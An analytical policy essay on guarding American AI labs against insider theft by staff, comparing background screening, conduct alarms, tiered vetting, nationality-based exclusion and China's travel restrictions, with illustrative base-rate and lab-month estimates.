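Suppose American AI companies employ 10,000 Chinese-born staff, ten of whom are thieves. A background screen, which looks at relatives, past employers and travel, catches 90 per cent of the thieves and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. A conduct alarm, which looks for signs such as unusual downloads, catches only half of the thieves but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others.

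| | Background screen | Conduct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves flagged | 9 | 5 |
| Thieves missed | 1 | 5 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 500 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a thief | about 2% | about 33% |

The background screen finds nearly twice as many thieves as the alarm, but investigators would have to clear about 55 innocent people for each thief, compared with two for the alarm. Almost everyone screened is innocent, so even a modest error rate means wrongly flagging many people. To match the alarm's ratio, the screen would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.2 per cent of people instead of 5 per cent.

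A lab could also run the alarm first and check the backgrounds of only the 15 or so people it flags. If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, both would flag four or five thieves and, more often than not, no innocent people.

These rates are invented, and in practice both methods would probably do worse. If an alarm wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of Google's six million daily uploads and downloads, it would produce 6,000 false alerts a day. A background check can't reveal a plan that an employee hasn't yet formed. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he uploaded his first file.

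The number of thieves is also unknown. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, says he is 90 per cent sure that there are Chinese spies in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Even if he is right, spies could be very rare. If about one person in every 2,200 were a spy, a workforce of 5,000 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. The rarer spies are, the larger the share of people on any list of suspects who will be innocent.

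### What each method misses

A screen aimed at Chinese-born staff misses thieves born elsewhere. Suppose the same companies employ another 20,000 people born elsewhere, who steal at the same rate. There are now 30 thieves, and the background screen still finds nine. A conduct alarm covering everyone finds 15 and wrongly flags about 30 people. The background screen catches more thieves only if Chinese-born staff are more than two and a half times as likely to steal as the others. That could be true of theft for China, but we can't tell from the known cases, because investigators have looked hardest at people with Chinese links.

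Other countries want AI secrets too. According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), the former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room was allegedly in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

An employee who is being pressured through relatives in China is hard to identify by any method. For example, police might visit an engineer's parents in Chengdu. A background check can show that he has parents in China, but so do thousands of his colleagues. Monitoring won't detect him if he only passes on what he remembers. His employer can limit how much he knows and give him a way to report the threat without losing his job. A policy of removing people with Chinese ties would give him a strong reason not to report it.

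There seems to be no public case of an AI lab employee stealing under such pressure, though anyone in that position would have good reason to hide it. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic has warned investors in a filing that state-backed actors could pressure its staff after they join. The filing also mentions people who apply for jobs under false identities. Checking applicants' identities, whatever country they come from, would help with that risk.

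Access limits work best on large files. If a lab capped data leaving its servers at one megabyte a second, copying a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 32 days. Copying a ten-page summary of the training method would take less than a second, and an engineer who had read it wouldn't need a copy. The people who develop a training method have to know it, so a lab can't shut out everyone who might take it.

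### Walls, alarms and new security staff

Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to figures Ma cites from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The hiring shows the companies are worried, but they don't seem to publish how many thieves they have caught or employees they have wrongly suspected.

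OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices as "tented spaces" behind turnstiles and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas, according to Financial Times reporting that Constantin summarises. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic says it combines strict vetting with access controls and monitoring for insider risk. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google had also tightened its vetting.

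Rooms with restricted access can reduce the lawful transfer of knowledge as well as theft because, unlike download alarms, they limit what honest employees learn and can later use elsewhere.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. RAND describes level 3 as enough to stop criminal groups and insiders. Protection against the most capable states requires level 5.

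The White House has also drawn up a framework that would limit access to a new model for all of a company's employees during a 30-day government review before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Companies would have to store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who opened it. These measures could catch someone trying to copy an unreleased model.

### Matching vetting to access

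Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the depth of vetting depends on what a person's job lets them access. Most employees would need only immigration-status and sanctions-list checks. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would get the closest scrutiny, including continuous checks.

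Limiting the background screen to staff in sensitive jobs would greatly reduce false suspicions. If only 300 of the 10,000 Chinese-born staff could move weights, screening only them would wrongly flag about 15 people instead of 500. It would miss thieves in less sensitive jobs, but they could do less damage. A lab has to look beyond access to weights when it chooses the sensitive jobs, since Ding took chip and data-centre designs.

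Questions about foreign contacts can make nationality a criterion again. Just Security bases its model on American arms export rules, under which nationality alone doesn't bar access, but companies can look for regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens. A woman who phones her mother in Chengdu every Sunday and visits each spring would meet both descriptions. Asking about undisclosed jobs, payments and dealings with officials would be fairer, because most people with family in China have none.

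Employment law also complicates vetting. California requires an employer that buys an investigative report on a job candidate to tell the candidate about it and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a candidate. Just Security suggests that the federal government could keep the sensitive information and send labs only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but candidates would lose their best chance of correcting a mistake.

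### False links to watch-listed organisations

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Research security staff often use publication databases to check whether someone has worked with an organisation on a government watch list. In July 2026 one of these databases, OpenAlex, announced that it had reviewed the printed addresses in papers, checking those its software had linked to 192 watch-listed organisations. It found and removed incorrect links for 6,191 addresses, which belonged to unrelated organisations with similar names. The software had matched the System Equipments division of Asahi Engineering, a Japanese company, to a Chinese entity on an American export blacklist, and a small American biotechnology company to a Russian institute with a similar acronym.

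These errors made up about 0.25 per cent of the 2.5 million addresses OpenAlex examined. The share of people affected could be higher or lower, because one address can appear on papers by many authors. The correction also dealt with only this kind of mistake, not with papers credited to a researcher's namesake.

An engineer who once published from Asahi could therefore have looked like a former employee of a blacklisted Chinese entity. If an American lab rejected her without explanation, she wouldn't know what had gone wrong. OpenAlex warns that false links can hold up a grant or start a foreign-influence review, though it names no one this has happened to. It advises analysts to check the address on the original paper before acting on a match, which takes a few minutes. Researchers can correct their own OpenAlex profiles, but many screeners use private databases that the people they check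 can't see.

### Limits by nationality

Supporters of excluding people by nationality argue that no amount of vetting is enough. In January 2026 eleven senators urged the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from working in America's national laboratories. According to *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), they argued that Chinese law forces citizens to help the country's intelligence services and that Beijing can threaten people abroad. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in June two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, cited more than 5,000 visits to the laboratories by Chinese nationals in a year. One scientist may account for several of those visits. The senators have introduced the GATE Act, a bill to restrict access for people from adversary countries.

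The argument for excluding people has some force. A background check can't show whether the police will threaten someone's parents next year, and a trained spy can avoid triggering alarms. Exclusion also works before people learn anything. Someone who has never worked on Gemini can't take its unpublished methods to ByteDance. Exclusion is therefore the only one of these methods that could prevent nearly all transfer, lawful or not, through the people it covers.

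A government laboratory designing weapons may reasonably exclude Chinese nationals and accept the loss of talent. An AI company would lose more by doing so, because researchers of Chinese origin make up such a large share of the people it could hire. Citizenship is also a poor guide to who is open to pressure, because Beijing can threaten the parents of a naturalised American as easily as those of a Chinese national. Excluding everyone born in China would cover more of the people open to pressure, but American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with narrow exceptions for national security.

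The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models had a similar gap. It exempted foreigners with green cards, so it would not have covered Ding, who has one. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and this, rather than staff theft, appears to have prompted the order. *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries.

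Just Security cites a report in The Information that some officials had already considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

An earlier restriction combined nationality with institutional ties. In May 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers connected with organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which directs civilian technology towards military uses. The proclamation exempted undergraduates. By that September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The restriction was narrower than excluding every Chinese national, but a tie to a university is weak evidence of what a particular student will do, and the government did not publish a full list of the affected institutions.

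Turning people away can also send their knowledge to a competitor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* points out that a researcher whom the government turns down on security grounds still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere. Similarly, an engineer whom a lab moves off a project because of her nationality keeps what she has learned and may find a Chinese offer more attractive.

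The administration's proposed six-figure charge for some H-1B petitions is not a security measure. It applies to workers from every country and does not help identify thieves among them. A leading AI company can easily afford it for a researcher it wants, but a start-up may not be able to, and some of the graduates it would have hired will go home. When asked about recruiting the world's best AI talent, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke mostly about electricians and other workers who build data centres and proposed no visa reforms, according to Lawfare.

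American universities rely more on disclosure. *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), a National Academies workshop report, lists standard forms on which researchers must declare all their funding, and the ban on joining malign foreign talent programmes. An AI company could also require every employee to declare outside jobs and shares in other firms. A thief could lie, as Ding did when Google questioned him, but the lie would give the company grounds to act without proving theft.

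### China's own travel limits

China now restricts the movement of its AI staff more directly than America does. Since early 2026 some leading researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad. By September the government had begun telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). The restrictions are not a complete ban on travel, and Bloomberg could not establish whether they cover the families of all restricted staff.

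Under wider rules that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they break its technology export rules and endanger the country's industrial or technological security. It can also bar people who engage in illegal activities abroad from leaving for six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, said that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

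Beijing wants to keep researchers and technology from reaching America. Its worries grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, which China later forced Meta to undo. But restrictions on leaving China also make returning riskier. An engineer in San Francisco who is considering a job at DeepSeek now has to ask whether she could still leave China to attend a conference in Vancouver or take her children to see friends in California. If she has a green card, she could lose it if China kept her from leaving for a long time.

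The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), reports Bloomberg's suggestion that the policy may force ambitious specialists to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Some would presumably leave while they still could, but America would gain only if it gave them visas. Nobody seems to have measured how the new limits affect departures or returns, and the limits are too recent to show up in the talent counts.

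### Effects on theft, mobility and returns

The table gives rough judgements of what each safeguard would do at an American lab.

| Safeguard | Directed theft | Ordinary mobility | Returns to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying weights and code | Can stop much of it | No direct effect | Little change |
| Closed teams for training methods | Reduces what a thief can reach | Reduces what a departing researcher knows | May rise if staff find the secrecy frustrating |
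| Conduct alarms for all staff | Can stop some of it | No direct effect | Little change if false alarms are rare |
| Vetting matched to access | Can stop some of it | Little effect | May rise if it singles out family ties |
| Exclusion by nationality | Stops thieves it covers, misses others | Reduces what people can learn in future | Likely to rise among current staff |
| H-1B fees and student visa limits | Almost no effect | Fewer people come | Likely to rise among recent graduates |
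| Faster green cards and better posts | Little effect | Slows it | Likely to fall |

In the student survey, family was the most common reason for returning, and most labs can do little about it beyond allowing long visits home. Labs can do more about promotion and working conditions, and the government can do more about visas.

Closed teams also slow a lab's own work, because researchers learn less from their colleagues. In the middle case for the two channels, halving both what departing researchers carry and what thieves can reach would deny China about 2.2 lab-months a year. Five leading American labs together do 60 lab-months of work a year, so if secrecy slowed them by more than about 3.6 per cent, America would lose more progress than it denied China. A lab could limit the slowdown by closing off only its newest training methods and letting researchers talk freely about older ones.

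In the same middle case, screening can easily backfire. If one in ten of the people a lab wrongly flags leaves for China, the background screen would send about 50 people there and the conduct alarm about one. If all 50 came from leading labs and each carried as much as the average returnee, Chinese labs would gain about 11 lab-months, more than they gain from theft in a decade. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the 50 would know the same things.

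Even so, a few departures would cancel the benefit of screening. A policy that ended directed theft completely would deny China 0.9 lab-months a year, and four additional returnees a year would give that back. The calculation changes if the lab is guarding against the rare theft of an unreleased model with all its code and research notes. If such a theft were worth 48 lab-months, Chinese labs would need more than 200 additional returnees to gain as much.
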